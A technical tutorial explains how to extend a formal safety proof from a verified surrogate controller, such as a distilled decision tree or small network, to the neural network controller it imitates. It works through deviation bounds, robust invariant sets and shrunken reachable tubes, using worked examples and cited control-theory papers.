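# Transferring a safety proof from a verified surrogate controller to the neural network it imitates

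## Why a proof about the surrogate does not yet cover the network

A neural network controller, or neural policy, is a neural network that controls a physical or simulated system. It takes in measurements of the system's current state and returns an action, such as a force, a steering angle, or a valve setting. Engineers usually obtain such a network by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by training it to copy another controller. These networks can perform very well on average, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. For a vehicle or a chemical reactor, engineers would like a proof that the system never enters a dangerous state.

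Safety proofs are hard to get for a large network. Xiang and Shao (2023) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* that the computation needed to find every output a network can produce over a range of inputs depends heavily on its number of layers and neurons. A system that runs for a long time requires this computation over and over. One alternative is to train a simpler controller to imitate the network and verify that controller instead. This surrogate may be a decision tree, a short program or a small network, and the training is called distillation. But the original network still runs on the real system. The proof covers only the surrogate, and extending it to the network takes a further argument.

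### The closed loop and two kinds of safety proof

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes its present condition. In cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a hinged pole, the state has four entries: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each time step the controller π maps the state to an action u = π(x), and the plant moves to a new state

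x⁺ = f(x, u) + w.

Here f is the model of the plant and w is the disturbance, which stands for wind, friction and whatever else the model leaves out. The proof assumes only that w lies in a known set W. Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop, a map from states to states with no action left to choose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes this map, without the disturbance, as a single function g. Because g includes the controller, replacing the surrogate with the network gives a different g, and a theorem proved for the surrogate's g does not automatically hold for the network's.

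Safety means the state stays inside a safe set X, for instance all states in which the pole is within twelve degrees of upright and the cart is on its track. There are two usual ways to prove this.

One way to prove safety is to find an invariant set, a set S inside X such that the closed loop takes every state in S to another state in S for every disturbance in W. Checking a single step is enough, because a state that starts in S is still in S after one step, and therefore after every later step. When the check allows for disturbances, the set is called a robust invariant set.

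The other approach is to compute a reachable tube. The verifier starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later, repeats the computation from there, and stops after N steps. If every set lies inside X, the system is safe for N steps, but the proof does not cover step N + 1. The computed sets are nearly always somewhat too large, because the exact sets have shapes that are hard to represent, and the excess at one step carries into the next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery controller, gives this compounding as the reason reachability tools for networks in closed loop cannot provide guarantees for unlimited time.

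Even simple controllers can be hard to verify. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies decision trees by cutting each box of states along the tree's thresholds, so that every piece receives a single action, and then moving each piece forward separately. The number of pieces grows, and in 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs of the paper's main method the verifier ran out of memory. No run reached a proof for the full 200 steps.

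### What a proof about a distilled tree is a proof of

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), the best-known early work on verifying a distilled controller, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. The tree is a branching series of threshold tests on single state variables, with an action at the end of each branch. VIPER runs the current tree, records the action the network would take in every state the tree visits, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. It gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

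For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained a small network to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, then extracted a tree from it. With the solver Z3, they proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole from tipping too far during the first ten time steps, for a small box of starting states and a linear approximation of the plant. They also proved a stability result, meaning that the system returns to its resting point, using a better model of the plant, a polynomial of degree five. Neither calculation includes a neural network, and the tree in the stability proof was not extracted from one. Neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, so Bastani and colleagues distilled another tree from a classical controller that they had computed from the plant's equations.

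Bastani and colleagues compared a neural network with a tree that imitates it on a toy version of the video game Pong. The network and the 31-node tree both played perfectly in 50 trial games. Using Z3, they nevertheless found a game that the tree loses. If the ball starts close to one side of the screen, the tree moves the paddle rapidly back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, though they had no way of knowing whether it had others. They then repaired the tree by hand, adding a node that selects a safer action in the region where it failed, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof is sound, but it does not cover the network. Since the original tree had a fault that the network lacked, the network may also have faults that the repaired tree lacks.

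The length of the horizon matters as much as the choice of controller. König and colleagues extracted 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify them for 200 steps. The three highest-scoring trees all pass at ten steps, but none of the 21 passes at 200. For 20 of them, simulation found episodes that violate the safety constraint within 200 steps. One high-scoring tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, which no ordinary test would catch. The ten-step proof from 2018 still stands because it concerns different trees, but it covers only ten steps.

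Recent work has not closed the gap. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distil the networks of a team of simulated drones into decision trees that choose the same action in 97.9% of held-out cases. With five drones, they compute a collision probability of 0.3% for a probabilistic model built from the trees. They acknowledge that they verify an abstraction, "not neural policies directly", and check the transfer by running the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes, where the collision rate is 0.2%. This result is encouraging, but they could have obtained it without the trees, so the formal proof has not yet added to the evidence that the networks are safe.

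### The deviation

Extending the proof to the network requires a measure of the difference between the two controllers that can be used in a proof. Percentage agreement is not enough, because it is an average over sampled states and a trajectory may pass through the states where the controllers disagree.

Write π_N for the network and π_S for the surrogate. The deviation in state x is the difference between their actions in that same state,

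d(x) = π_N(x) − π_S(x).

If the action is a single number, the size of the deviation is its absolute value. If the action has several components, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, a norm turns the list of differences into one number. The infinity norm takes the largest component in absolute value, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary distance. A deviation bound ε on a set of states D is a number with ‖d(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D. Xiang and Shao use the smallest such number, the supremum of the deviation over the set, when they replace a large network controller with a smaller one for verification. A bound on D does not limit the deviation at states outside D, even nearby ones.

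A proof about the surrogate also covers the network if the two always choose the same action. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to convert a network with discrete actions into a tree that returns the same action for every input. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so it is more flexible than a tree that tests one variable at a time. Chang and colleagues verify the tree and run the network. Verification ran up to 21 times faster on one benchmark, a car that must climb out of a valley, but only about twice as fast on cart-pole. Most surrogates only approximate their networks, and Chang and colleagues call choosing a good measure of approximation quality an open problem in itself.

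### A small deviation can still be fatal

It is tempting to think that a small enough ε settles the matter. A plant with a single state variable is enough to refute this. Let

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

with safe set |x| ≤ 1 and no disturbance. Left alone, the state grows by a fifth at every step. The surrogate u = −0.2x cancels the growth exactly and gives x⁺ = x. Every state stays where it is, so the whole interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant set and the surrogate is safe for all time. The proof takes one line and there is nothing wrong with it.

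Now let the network's action be u = −0.2x + 0.01. The deviation is 0.01 in every state, which most people would call an excellent imitation. The network's closed loop is x⁺ = x + 0.01. Starting from 0, the middle of the safe set, the state reaches 1 after 100 steps and leaves the safe set at step 101. Improving the imitation tenfold, to a constant error of 0.001, only delays the exit to step 1001.

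The problem is in the surrogate, which is safe but has no margin. Nothing in its closed loop pushes the state back towards the middle, so errors of the same sign add up indefinitely. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a related problem in verifying networks directly, where a policy can be robust to small input changes at every step and still violate the safety constraint over a long horizon because the errors compound. A 50-step test of the network starting from the middle would not have revealed the failure.

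### Making room

There are two repairs, and both involve adding or subtracting sets. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B is the set of all points a + b with a in A and b in B. For example, if A is the interval [−1, 1] and B is [−0.1, 0.1], then A ⊕ B is [−1.1, 1.1]. The Pontryagin difference A ⊖ B is the set of all z such that z + b lies in A for every b in B. In other words, it contains every shift z that keeps the whole of B inside A. For the same two intervals, it is [−0.9, 0.9]. If B were longer than A, no shift would make it fit, and the difference would be empty.

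Xiang and Shao use the sum to get from the small network back to the large one. Every action of the large network lies in the small network's set of possible actions, enlarged by a ball whose radius is the deviation bound. (Their printed formula has half the bound as the radius, which is too little by their own definition: if the surrogate's only action is 0 and the network's is ε, a ball of radius ε/2 does not reach it.)

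The first repair enlarges the disturbance set. The network's action is the surrogate's action plus d(x), so the network's closed loop is the surrogate's closed loop with an extra disturbance. In the example the action is added directly to the plant's state update, so the inflated disturbance set is W ⊕ [−ε, ε]. A safety proof for the surrogate against this set covers every controller within ε of the surrogate, including the network. For u = −0.2x the check correctly fails, because a disturbance of 0.01 moves the state from x = 1 to 1.01. For u = −0.3x the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x, and the check passes because no state in the interval can get beyond 0.91 in one step.

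The second repair shrinks the safe set and leaves the disturbance unchanged. If the network's trajectory stays within r of the surrogate's trajectory from the same start, it is enough to show that the surrogate stays inside the tightened safe set, X ⊖ [−r, r]. In the example, the two trajectories separate by at most 0.01 per step. Over 20 steps, r is 0.2 and the tightened set runs from −0.8 to 0.8. The surrogate holds every state in this set fixed, so the network is safe for 20 steps from any of them. Over 100 steps, r is 1 and the tightened set contains only 0. Over 101 steps, it is empty, which agrees with the direct calculation.

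### The same argument in predictive control

Much of the evidence on how these repairs perform comes from model predictive control, where the network imitates the verified controller instead of the other way around. At every time step, a model predictive controller solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of actions over the next N steps and applies the first action. It then repeats the process from the new state. The theory of its safety is well developed, but the optimisation takes computing time, so engineers who need fast decisions on cheap hardware train a network to reproduce the controller's actions.

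Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, design a predictive controller that remains safe under any error in its actions up to η in the infinity norm, then train a network until its actions stay within η of the controller's. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, follow the same plan but certify the error differently. They leave room for the network's error by restricting the controller to the Pontryagin difference of the allowed actions and a ball of radius ε, and they tighten the constraints on the predicted states by sets that grow with each prediction step. The states from which the controller's optimization problem has a solution then form a robust invariant set for any disturbance no larger than ε times a constant that measures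 how strongly the plant responds to its input.

The two repairs therefore appear here together, and the reasoning is the same as for a distilled surrogate. The verified controller must tolerate every action error up to ε, and the network must lie within ε of that controller in every state that the network's own closed loop can reach. Neither condition depends on which controller came first or whether anyone trained one to resemble the other. The sign of the difference between them is also irrelevant, because a ball around zero that contains a difference d also contains −d. *Vancomycert* mentions VerSAILLE, a method that does not use imitation. It starts from a control envelope, a description of permissible control behaviour with a safety proof for unlimited time, and any network that meets the resulting specification inherits the guarantee.

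The direction of imitation matters to the engineer when a check fails. Hertneck and colleagues retrain the network and leave the predictive controller and its tolerance unchanged. In distillation the network is fixed, so the engineer can only look for another surrogate. A new surrogate has a new tolerance and a new deviation from the network, so both checks must be repeated. The search cannot succeed if the network itself is unsafe.

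## Treating the deviation as a disturbance: robust invariant sets

Enlarging the disturbance set turns the question about the network into one about the surrogate under extra disturbances. Control theorists studied disturbed systems long before anyone used neural networks as controllers, so many older results can be used here.

### The theorem and its proof

Let S be a set of states inside the safe set X, and suppose that two conditions hold.

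1. The surrogate keeps the system in S even when its action is off by up to ε. In symbols, f(x, π_S(x) + e) + w ∈ S for every x in S, every error e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε and every w in W.
2. The deviation is at most ε on S, so ‖π_N(x) − π_S(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in S.

Then S is a robust invariant set for the network, and the network is safe for all time from every starting state in S.

To prove this, take any state x in S and any disturbance w in W. The network's action is π_N(x) = π_S(x) + d(x). Because x is in S, the deviation d(x) has size at most ε, so it is one of the errors e that the surrogate withstands. The next state is therefore in S. Since x and w were arbitrary, S is robustly invariant for the network.

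The proof uses only the bound ε on the network's deviation from the surrogate within S, so the network can be large, discontinuous, or badly trained outside S. For the same reason, the surrogate has to keep the system safe under every sequence of errors up to ε, including sequences that no real network would produce.

The deviation bound holds only on S, but induction over time shows that it keeps the state in S under the network. The system starts in S, so the bound applies at time 0 and the state at time 1 is also in S. The bound then applies at time 1, so the state at time 2 is in S, and so on. The argument is not circular because each step uses the bound only at a state already known to be in S. It would be circular if an engineer measured the deviation along recorded runs of the surrogate and assumed that the network visits the same states. In general it does not, because the deviation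 can push the system off those runs at the first step. Alsmeier and colleagues first state their error condition along the network's own trajectory, which is unknown in advance. Their final theorem requires the condition at almost every state of the invariant set, and an engineer can work on that before the network ever runs.

Restricting the bound to S can save a lot of work. For a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, Alsmeier and colleagues laid a grid of 194,481 points over the safe set. Less than a third of the points (60,626) belonged to the invariant set of their predictive controller, and they collected the final training data only in that region. But the grid approximates the invariant set from inside, and a subset of an invariant set need not be invariant itself. All 16,000 states in their test runs stayed inside the approximation, but a proof needs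 the deviation bound to hold throughout a set that has passed the invariance check.

### How much deviation a surrogate tolerates

For the earlier plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with safe set |x| ≤ 1, the surrogate u = −0.7x gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e, where e is the action error and |e| ≤ ε. From any state in the safe set, the next state is at most 0.5 + ε in size, so the set is invariant as long as ε ≤ 0.5. The surrogate's tolerance is therefore 0.5. This figure is exact, because at x = 1 an error of 0.51 moves the state to 1.01.

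Smaller intervals can be invariant too. The interval from −r to r is invariant when 0.5r + ε ≤ r, that is, when r ≥ 2ε. If the deviation is at most 0.1, the smallest invariant interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and every trajectory that starts in the safe set ends up inside that interval or arbitrarily close to it. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, prove a version for any number of state variables. Let L be a closed convex set that contains the origin. If one undisturbed step maps L into λL, with λ below 1, and every disturbance lies in νL, then scaling L by ν/(1 − λ) gives an invariant set. In our example, L is the interval from −1 to 1, λ is 0.5 and ν is ε, so the scaling factor is 2ε.

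A surrogate that pulls the state back less firmly has less tolerance and a larger smallest interval:

| Surrogate | Closed loop without error | Tolerance on [−1, 1] | Radius of the smallest invariant interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.2x | x⁺ = x | 0 | none exists if ε > 0 |
| u = −0.3x | x⁺ = 0.9x | 0.1 | 10ε |
| u = −0.7x | x⁺ = 0.5x | 0.5 | 2ε |
| u = −1.2x | x⁺ = 0 | 1 | ε |

A surrogate that imitates the network less closely can be more useful. Suppose the network computes u = −0.3x. The surrogate u = −0.2x is within 0.1 of it everywhere on the interval, but its tolerance is zero, so its proof does not transfer. The surrogate u = −0.7x deviates by as much as 0.4, but its tolerance is 0.5, so its proof does transfer. An engineer who distils a surrogate for this purpose should therefore look for a tolerance that exceeds the deviation by a wide margin, rather than minimize the deviation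 alone.

The theorem also correctly fails to certify the unsafe network from the earlier example, u = −0.2x + 0.01. Its deviation from u = −0.7x is 0.5x + 0.01, which reaches 0.51 at x = 1 and just exceeds the tolerance. No other surrogate could have proved the network safe on this interval, because the state does leave the interval under the network's control.

But a network that exceeds the tolerance can still be safe. The controller u = −1.3x deviates from u = −0.7x by up to 0.6, at the ends of the interval. Its closed loop is x⁺ = −0.1x, which is safer than the surrogate's because the deviation always pushes the state inwards. The network u = −0.7x + 0.6 has the same maximum deviation, but from x = 0 it takes the state to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, which is outside the interval. The bound cannot distinguish these two networks because it depends only on the maximum size of the deviation,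 not on its direction or where it occurs. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, make the same point about their own tolerance. An error above that tolerance would do harm only if it occurred in the worst part of the state space, which they consider unlikely but cannot rule out.

Letting ε vary with the state can recover some of the lost information. The proof applies the bound to one state at a time, so the bound need not be the same everywhere. At state x, the surrogate u = −0.7x can absorb any error up to 1 − 0.5|x|, which is twice as much at the centre as at the edge. A network that imitates the surrogate badly near the centre but well near the edge can therefore pass this finer check even if it fails the uniform one.

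Another option is to choose a smaller S. On the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, the tolerance of u = −0.7x is only 0.2, but the deviation bound has to hold only on that interval. If the network stays within 0.1 of the surrogate there, it is safe from every starting state in the interval, even if it deviates far more outside it.

### Real disturbances and actuator limits

Wind, friction and model errors reduce the deviation that the surrogate can tolerate. In a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with disturbance w in a set W, an action error e shifts the next state by Be. If E is the set of action errors of size at most ε, the deviation contributes the set BE of all such shifts. The surrogate then needs an invariant set for the inflated disturbance set W ⊕ BE. If the plant in the scalar example also has a disturbance of up to 0.1, the inflated set is the interval of radius 0.1 + ε, and the tolerance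 of u = −0.7x drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

In the reactor example, Alsmeier and colleagues allow an action error of 0.05 and estimate that such an error changes the next state by at most a twentieth of its size. The deviation therefore contributes up to 0.0025 to the total disturbance, while external noise contributes 0.001, so most of the robustness in their predictive controller is needed to absorb the network's error.

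Actuator limits impose a separate constraint. If U is the set of actions the hardware can carry out, the surrogate's action plus any error in E must stay in U, so the surrogate may use only the smaller set U ⊖ E. The reactor's feed concentration can range from 1.00 to 1.50 moles per litre, and allowing 0.05 for the network's error leaves the predictive controller a range of 1.05 to 1.45. In the scalar example, suppose the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction. The surrogate u = −0.7x uses up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the deviation, less than the 0.5 that the invariance check alone would allow.

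Clipping the network's output to the allowed range avoids this loss. The surrogate's action is already in range, so clipping can only bring the network's action closer to it. At x = 1, for example, a deviation of −0.5 would make the network output −1.2, but the actuator would apply −1 and the next state would be 0.2, which is inside the set. With clipping, the tolerance is 0.5 again. Fabiani and Goulart propose this for any polytope of allowed actions, using the nearest allowed action in Euclidean distance. Their argument is sound when each action component has its own limits, which is the usual case. When the limits couple the components, it can fail for the infinity norm they use. If only multiples of (2, 1) are allowed, the nearest allowed action to (1, 1) is (1.2, 0.6), so the largest component grows from 1 to 1.2. An engineer with coupled limits should measure the deviation in the Euclidean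 norm.

### What a ball in state space loses

For a nonlinear plant, the effect of an action error depends on the state, and there is no single matrix B. Alsmeier and colleagues handle this with the plant's Lipschitz constant in the action, L_u, which satisfies

‖f(x, u) − f(x, u′)‖ ≤ L_u ‖u − u′‖

for all states and actions of interest. An action error of at most ε then moves the next state by at most L_u·ε, so they replace the deviation with an arbitrary disturbance from a ball of that radius. This has a practical advantage, since most of the theory of robust predictive control assumes disturbances that act on the state.

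The ball is usually much larger than the set of shifts that an action error can cause. Its radius is computed everywhere from L_u, which describes the state in which the plant responds most strongly. The ball also extends in all directions, whereas actuators push in only a few. Alsmeier and colleagues also test a model of a vertically moving drone, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. A thrust error of 3 newtons, their allowance for the network, changes the drone's velocity by 0.15 metres per second in one step and does not affect its altitude until the next. The corresponding ball also contains sudden altitude jumps of 0.15 metres, which no thrust error could produce.

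These impossible disturbances can use up the whole tolerance. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) discuss a mechanical system with position p, velocity v and a force u that sets the acceleration. The system runs in continuous time, so invariance means that the state never moves outwards on the boundary of S, a condition they attribute to Nagumo, citing Blanchini's 1999 survey of set invariance. No controller can make the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 invariant, because at the corner p = v = 1 the position is increasing whatever the force. Adding the constraint |p + v| ≤ 1 cuts off two corners and leaves a set that is invariant under the controller u = −2p − 3v.

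The set tolerates any action error e of magnitude up to 1 added to that controller. On the edge p = 1, the extra constraint forces v to be zero or negative, so the position cannot increase, whatever the error. On the edge v = 1, the velocity changes at the rate −2p − 3 + e, which is at most −1 + e. On the edge p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2 + e. Neither rate is positive when e is at most 1, and the opposite edges behave the same way by symmetry. If the disturbance can instead be any vector in a ball, it can also push the position directly. At p = 1 and v = 0 the position is momentarily still, so the slightest outward push takes the state out of the set, and this set's tolerance falls from 1 to 0. A different set might tolerate a small ball, but the engineer would have to find it only to handle disturbances that cannot occur.

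### Reusing a proof that has slack

So far the surrogate's proof has had to include the action errors from the start. Sometimes the engineer already has a proof without them, in the form of a barrier function B. This is a function of the state that is zero or negative on S and positive outside it. To show invariance, it is enough that B is still at most zero after one step from any state in S. Suppose the proof establishes more than that, namely

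B(f(x, π_S(x)) + w) ≤ −γ for every x in S and every w in W,

with a positive slack γ. Replacing the surrogate's action with the network's moves the next state by at most L_u·ε. If L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B, the barrier value rises by at most L_B·L_u·ε. The network therefore keeps the system in S whenever

L_B · L_u · ε ≤ γ.

The tolerance is at least γ/(L_B·L_u). The constants L_B and L_u must hold on a region that contains the next states of both controllers, including any outside S. For the surrogate u = −0.7x and the barrier B(x) = |x| − 1, the slack γ is 0.5 and both constants are 1, which gives the same tolerance of 0.5 as before. A larger slack alone does not mean a larger tolerance, since doubling B doubles both γ and L_B. Like the ball, this bound treats every movement of the state as if it went straight towards the boundary. However, it allows a finished proof to be reused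 without rerunning the verifier on an enlarged problem.

Fabiani and Goulart make a closely related argument for linear plants, where a network imitates a verified predictive controller. They use a Lyapunov function V, which is positive away from the resting point. Let S be the set where V ≤ c. If the predictive controller reduces V to at most λV in one step, with λ below 1, then after one step from S, V is at least (1 − λ)c below c. A disturbance can raise V by at most its size times the Lipschitz constant of V, so S remains invariant when that product is at most (1 − λ)c. Li and colleagues give a similar condition for general bounded disturbances, requiring the disturbance's effect on V to stay within a fixed fraction of the level that defines the set.

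Fabiani and Goulart trained networks for six arrangements of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with every action limited to between −1 and 1. The largest deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.283 and the tolerance from 0.47 to 1.78, and every network passed comfortably. In the two cases where the tolerance is above 1, a network that always returned zero would also pass, since it could never be more than 1 away from an allowed action. That is plausible because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control, but it means that the plant accounts for much of the margin. Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities in the formula numerically, so the tolerances are not fully proved.

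They also give a second, stricter condition under which the system converges to the resting point itself, not just to a region around it. This condition limits how quickly the deviation may change from one state to another. Two of the six networks failed it, one by a factor of about ten, yet both performed almost identically to the predictive controller in simulations from 1,000 starting states. As in the scalar example, a failed check does not settle whether the system converges.

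### Computing the smallest and largest invariant sets

In one dimension, an engineer can find every invariant interval with a line of algebra. More state variables require an algorithm, and the theory is most complete when both the plant and the surrogate are linear. The closed loop is then x⁺ = Mx + v, where the matrix M combines the plant with the surrogate and v is any element of the inflated set W′ = W ⊕ BE. Of particular interest are the minimal robust invariant set, which is the smallest closed set that the system never leaves, and the maximal one, which is the largest invariant set inside the safe set X.

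The minimal set contains everything the disturbances can reach from the origin. After one step this is W′, after two steps it is W′ ⊕ MW′, and in the limit it is the infinite sum

W′ ⊕ MW′ ⊕ M²W′ ⊕ …

For x⁺ = 0.5x + e, the radii add up to ε + 0.5ε + 0.25ε + …, which is 2ε. In higher dimensions each term usually adds new faces to the set, and Trodden (2016), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, notes that an exact representation is generally impossible to compute. The standard solution comes from Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*. Their method produces a slightly larger set that is itself invariant and can be made as close to the minimal one as desired. It stops the sum after s terms, once the next term MˢW′ fits inside αW′ for some α below 1, and then enlarges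 the result by the factor 1/(1 − α) to make up for the missing terms. In the scalar example, one term with α = 0.5 gives a radius of exactly 2ε.

Trodden's own method is quicker but less precise. The engineer fixes the directions of the faces in advance, and a single linear program finds the smallest invariant polytope with faces in those directions. If no such polytope exists, the program has no finite solution, so solving it also shows whether the chosen directions work.

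Working backwards from the safe set gives the maximal invariant set. Let X₀ be the safe set, let X₁ be the states in X₀ from which every possible next state lies in X₀, let X₂ be those from which every possible next state lies in X₁, and so on. Then X_k contains exactly the states that are guaranteed to stay safe for k steps. If two consecutive sets are equal, they are the maximal invariant set and the iteration can stop. *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems* (Kolmanovsky and Gilbert, 1998) brought together the theory for linear systems with bounded disturbances, and Wang and Axehill have since extended it.

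For the surrogate u = −0.7x with ε at most 0.5, the iteration stops immediately because X₁ is the whole interval. With ε = 0.6, X₁ has radius 0.8, X₂ has radius 0.4 and X₃ is empty, so no starting state is guaranteed to stay safe for three steps. Wang and Axehill prove that, for a stable closed loop with bounded disturbances and a closed safe set, an invariant set exists inside the safe set if and only if the minimal invariant set fits there. At ε = 0.6, the minimal invariant set is an interval of radius 1.2, which does not fit.

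With this rule, an engineer can calculate the tolerance directly. For a linear closed loop, the deviation's contribution to the minimal set grows in proportion to ε, so the engineer only needs to compute it once, for ε = 1, and find the largest scale at which it still fits inside the safe set together with the contribution of the real disturbances. That scale is the largest tolerance that any choice of S could have.

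Every closed invariant set S in the safe set lies between the minimal and the maximal one. The maximal set covers the most starting states, but the deviation bound has to hold on all of it. A set close to the minimal one requires the bound on far fewer states, but the guarantee then applies only to systems that start near the resting point.

Many surrogates, such as small networks with rectified linear units, are piecewise linear. Wang and Axehill allow the matrix M to vary from step to step within a known family, which can represent such a surrogate if the engineer treats any constant offsets in the pieces as disturbances. The check is stricter than necessary because it allows every piece to be active in every state. Stability of each piece alone is not enough to pass it, since switching between stable matrices can still drive the state away from the origin.

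### Invariant sets for neural loops

When the surrogate is itself a small network, recent tools can certify invariant sets with the network in the loop. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) checks that from every state where a function V is at most ρ, V is still at most ρ after one step under any disturbance within a bound. The check uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's outputs over a box of inputs. Because α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities, the check omits a small region around the origin.

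Harapanahalli and Coogan describe a polytope by upper and lower limits on chosen combinations of the state variables, and derive a larger system whose variables are those limits. If evaluating this larger system at a single point shows every limit moving inwards, the polytope is invariant under all disturbances within the stated bounds, so they don't need to search the whole region. The test is fast enough to repeat throughout training, and they report that it scales to systems with more than 50 states. Because it relies on approximate bounds, it can fail for a polytope that is actually invariant.

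Their training method suggests a way to produce better surrogates. It adds a penalty for failing the invariance test to the engineer's existing loss function. For a surrogate, that loss would be the imitation error, and the test would treat the action error as one more disturbance. Training would then reduce the deviation and enforce a chosen tolerance at the same time, which ordinary distillation does not attempt. If the same tools can handle the original network, the surrogate may not be needed, but the tools are still too slow or too imprecise for many networks.

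## Tubes and shrunken safe regions

Many surrogates have safety proofs that use a reachable tube rather than an invariant set. An engineer can reuse such a proof by shrinking the safe set instead of enlarging the disturbance set. This requires a bound on how far the network's trajectory may drift from the surrogate's.

### How far the two trajectories can separate

Start both closed loops in the same state and let the same disturbances act on them. At some later step the network's loop is in state x and the surrogate's loop is in state s. Their next states are

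x⁺ = f(x, π_N(x)) + w and s⁺ = f(s, π_S(s)) + w.

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the disturbance and leaves a difference between two terms with different states and different controllers. To bound this difference, one can add and subtract an intermediate term so that only the state or the controller changes at each step. There are two candidates for the intermediate term.

**Comparing the controllers at the network's state.** The intermediate term is f(x, π_S(x)), the state the surrogate would produce from where the network is now:

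x⁺ − s⁺ = [f(x, π_N(x)) − f(x, π_S(x))] + [f(x, π_S(x)) − f(s, π_S(s))].

In the first bracket only the actions differ, by at most ε, so its size is at most L_u·ε. In the second bracket only the states differ, so its size is at most L_S·‖x − s‖, where L_S is the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate's closed loop.

**Comparing them at the surrogate's state.** Now the intermediate term is f(s, π_N(s)):

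x⁺ − s⁺ = [f(x, π_N(x)) − f(s, π_N(s))] + [f(s, π_N(s)) − f(s, π_S(s))].

The first bracket is at most L_N·‖x − s‖, where L_N is the Lipschitz constant of the network's closed loop, and the second is at most L_u·ε.

Both routes lead to the same recursion. Let r(k) be a bound on the separation at step k, with r(0) = 0. Then

r(k+1) = L·r(k) + L_u·ε,

where L is L_S or L_N. Each step multiplies the old separation by L and adds a fresh error. After k steps the sum is

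r(k) = L_u·ε·(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = L_u·ε·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, this becomes k·L_u·ε, the steady drift of the first example. If L < 1, the radius never exceeds L_u·ε/(1 − L). If the two starting states differ by up to r(0), the radius gains an extra term, Lᵏ·r(0).

The routes differ in what the engineer has to know:

| Controllers compared at | Lipschitz constant needed | Where the deviation must be at most ε | Discontinuous surrogate allowed |
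|---|---|---|---|
| the network's state | surrogate's closed loop | the surrogate's tube, widened by r(k) | no |
| the surrogate's state | network's closed loop | the surrogate's tube only | yes |

Comparing the two controllers at the network's state requires a bound on their deviation at states the network has not yet reached. Induction over time justifies this, as it did for invariant sets. At step k the network is within r(k) of a state in the surrogate's tube, so it is enough to pick an ε, widen the tube by the resulting r(k) at each step, and check that the deviation is at most ε throughout the widened tube. If the check fails, the engineer tries again with a larger ε, which gives a wider tube.

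Comparing the two controllers at the surrogate's state avoids that circularity, because the verifier has already computed where the surrogate goes. However, this requires a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop with the large, hard-to-analyse network, on a region that contains both trajectories.

### Verifying the surrogate against a smaller set

Let B(r) be the ball of radius r around zero. If, for every step k up to K, all states the surrogate can reach at step k lie in the tightened safe set X ⊖ B(r(k)), then the network stays in X for K steps.

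For any run of the network, the verifier covered the surrogate's run from the same start with the same disturbances, so the surrogate's state at step k lies in X ⊖ B(r(k)). The network's state at step k differs from the surrogate's by a vector in B(r(k)), so the network's state lies in X.

For a robot among obstacles, shrinking the safe set means enlarging every obstacle by r(k). Because r(k) grows with time, the surrogate may pass closer to an obstacle early in the run than later.

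An engineer who has kept the surrogate's reachable sets does not have to run the verifier again. Let m(k) be the distance from the reachable set at step k to the nearest unsafe state. The proof transfers if r(k) ≤ m(k) at every step, which means that

ε ≤ m(k) / (L_u·(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)) for every k from 1 to K.

The smallest of these K numbers is the surrogate's tolerance. The engineer can also use a separate L for each step, measured only on that step's part of the tube. This is often worth doing because a plant may magnify errors strongly in a few places and hardly at all elsewhere.

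### The value of feedback

For the earlier plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with the surrogate u = −0.7x and a deviation of at most 0.01, L_u is 1 and L is 0.5, so the tube's radius at step k is 0.02·(1 − 0.5ᵏ). The network's trajectory therefore stays within 0.02 of the surrogate's. The smallest invariant interval also has radius 0.02, but the tube gives more information because it locates the state near a particular trajectory, not just somewhere in a set.

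The result depends heavily on how the engineer arrives at L:

| How the engineer obtains L | L | Radius at step 10 | Radius at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop as one function | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plant alone, feedback ignored | 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
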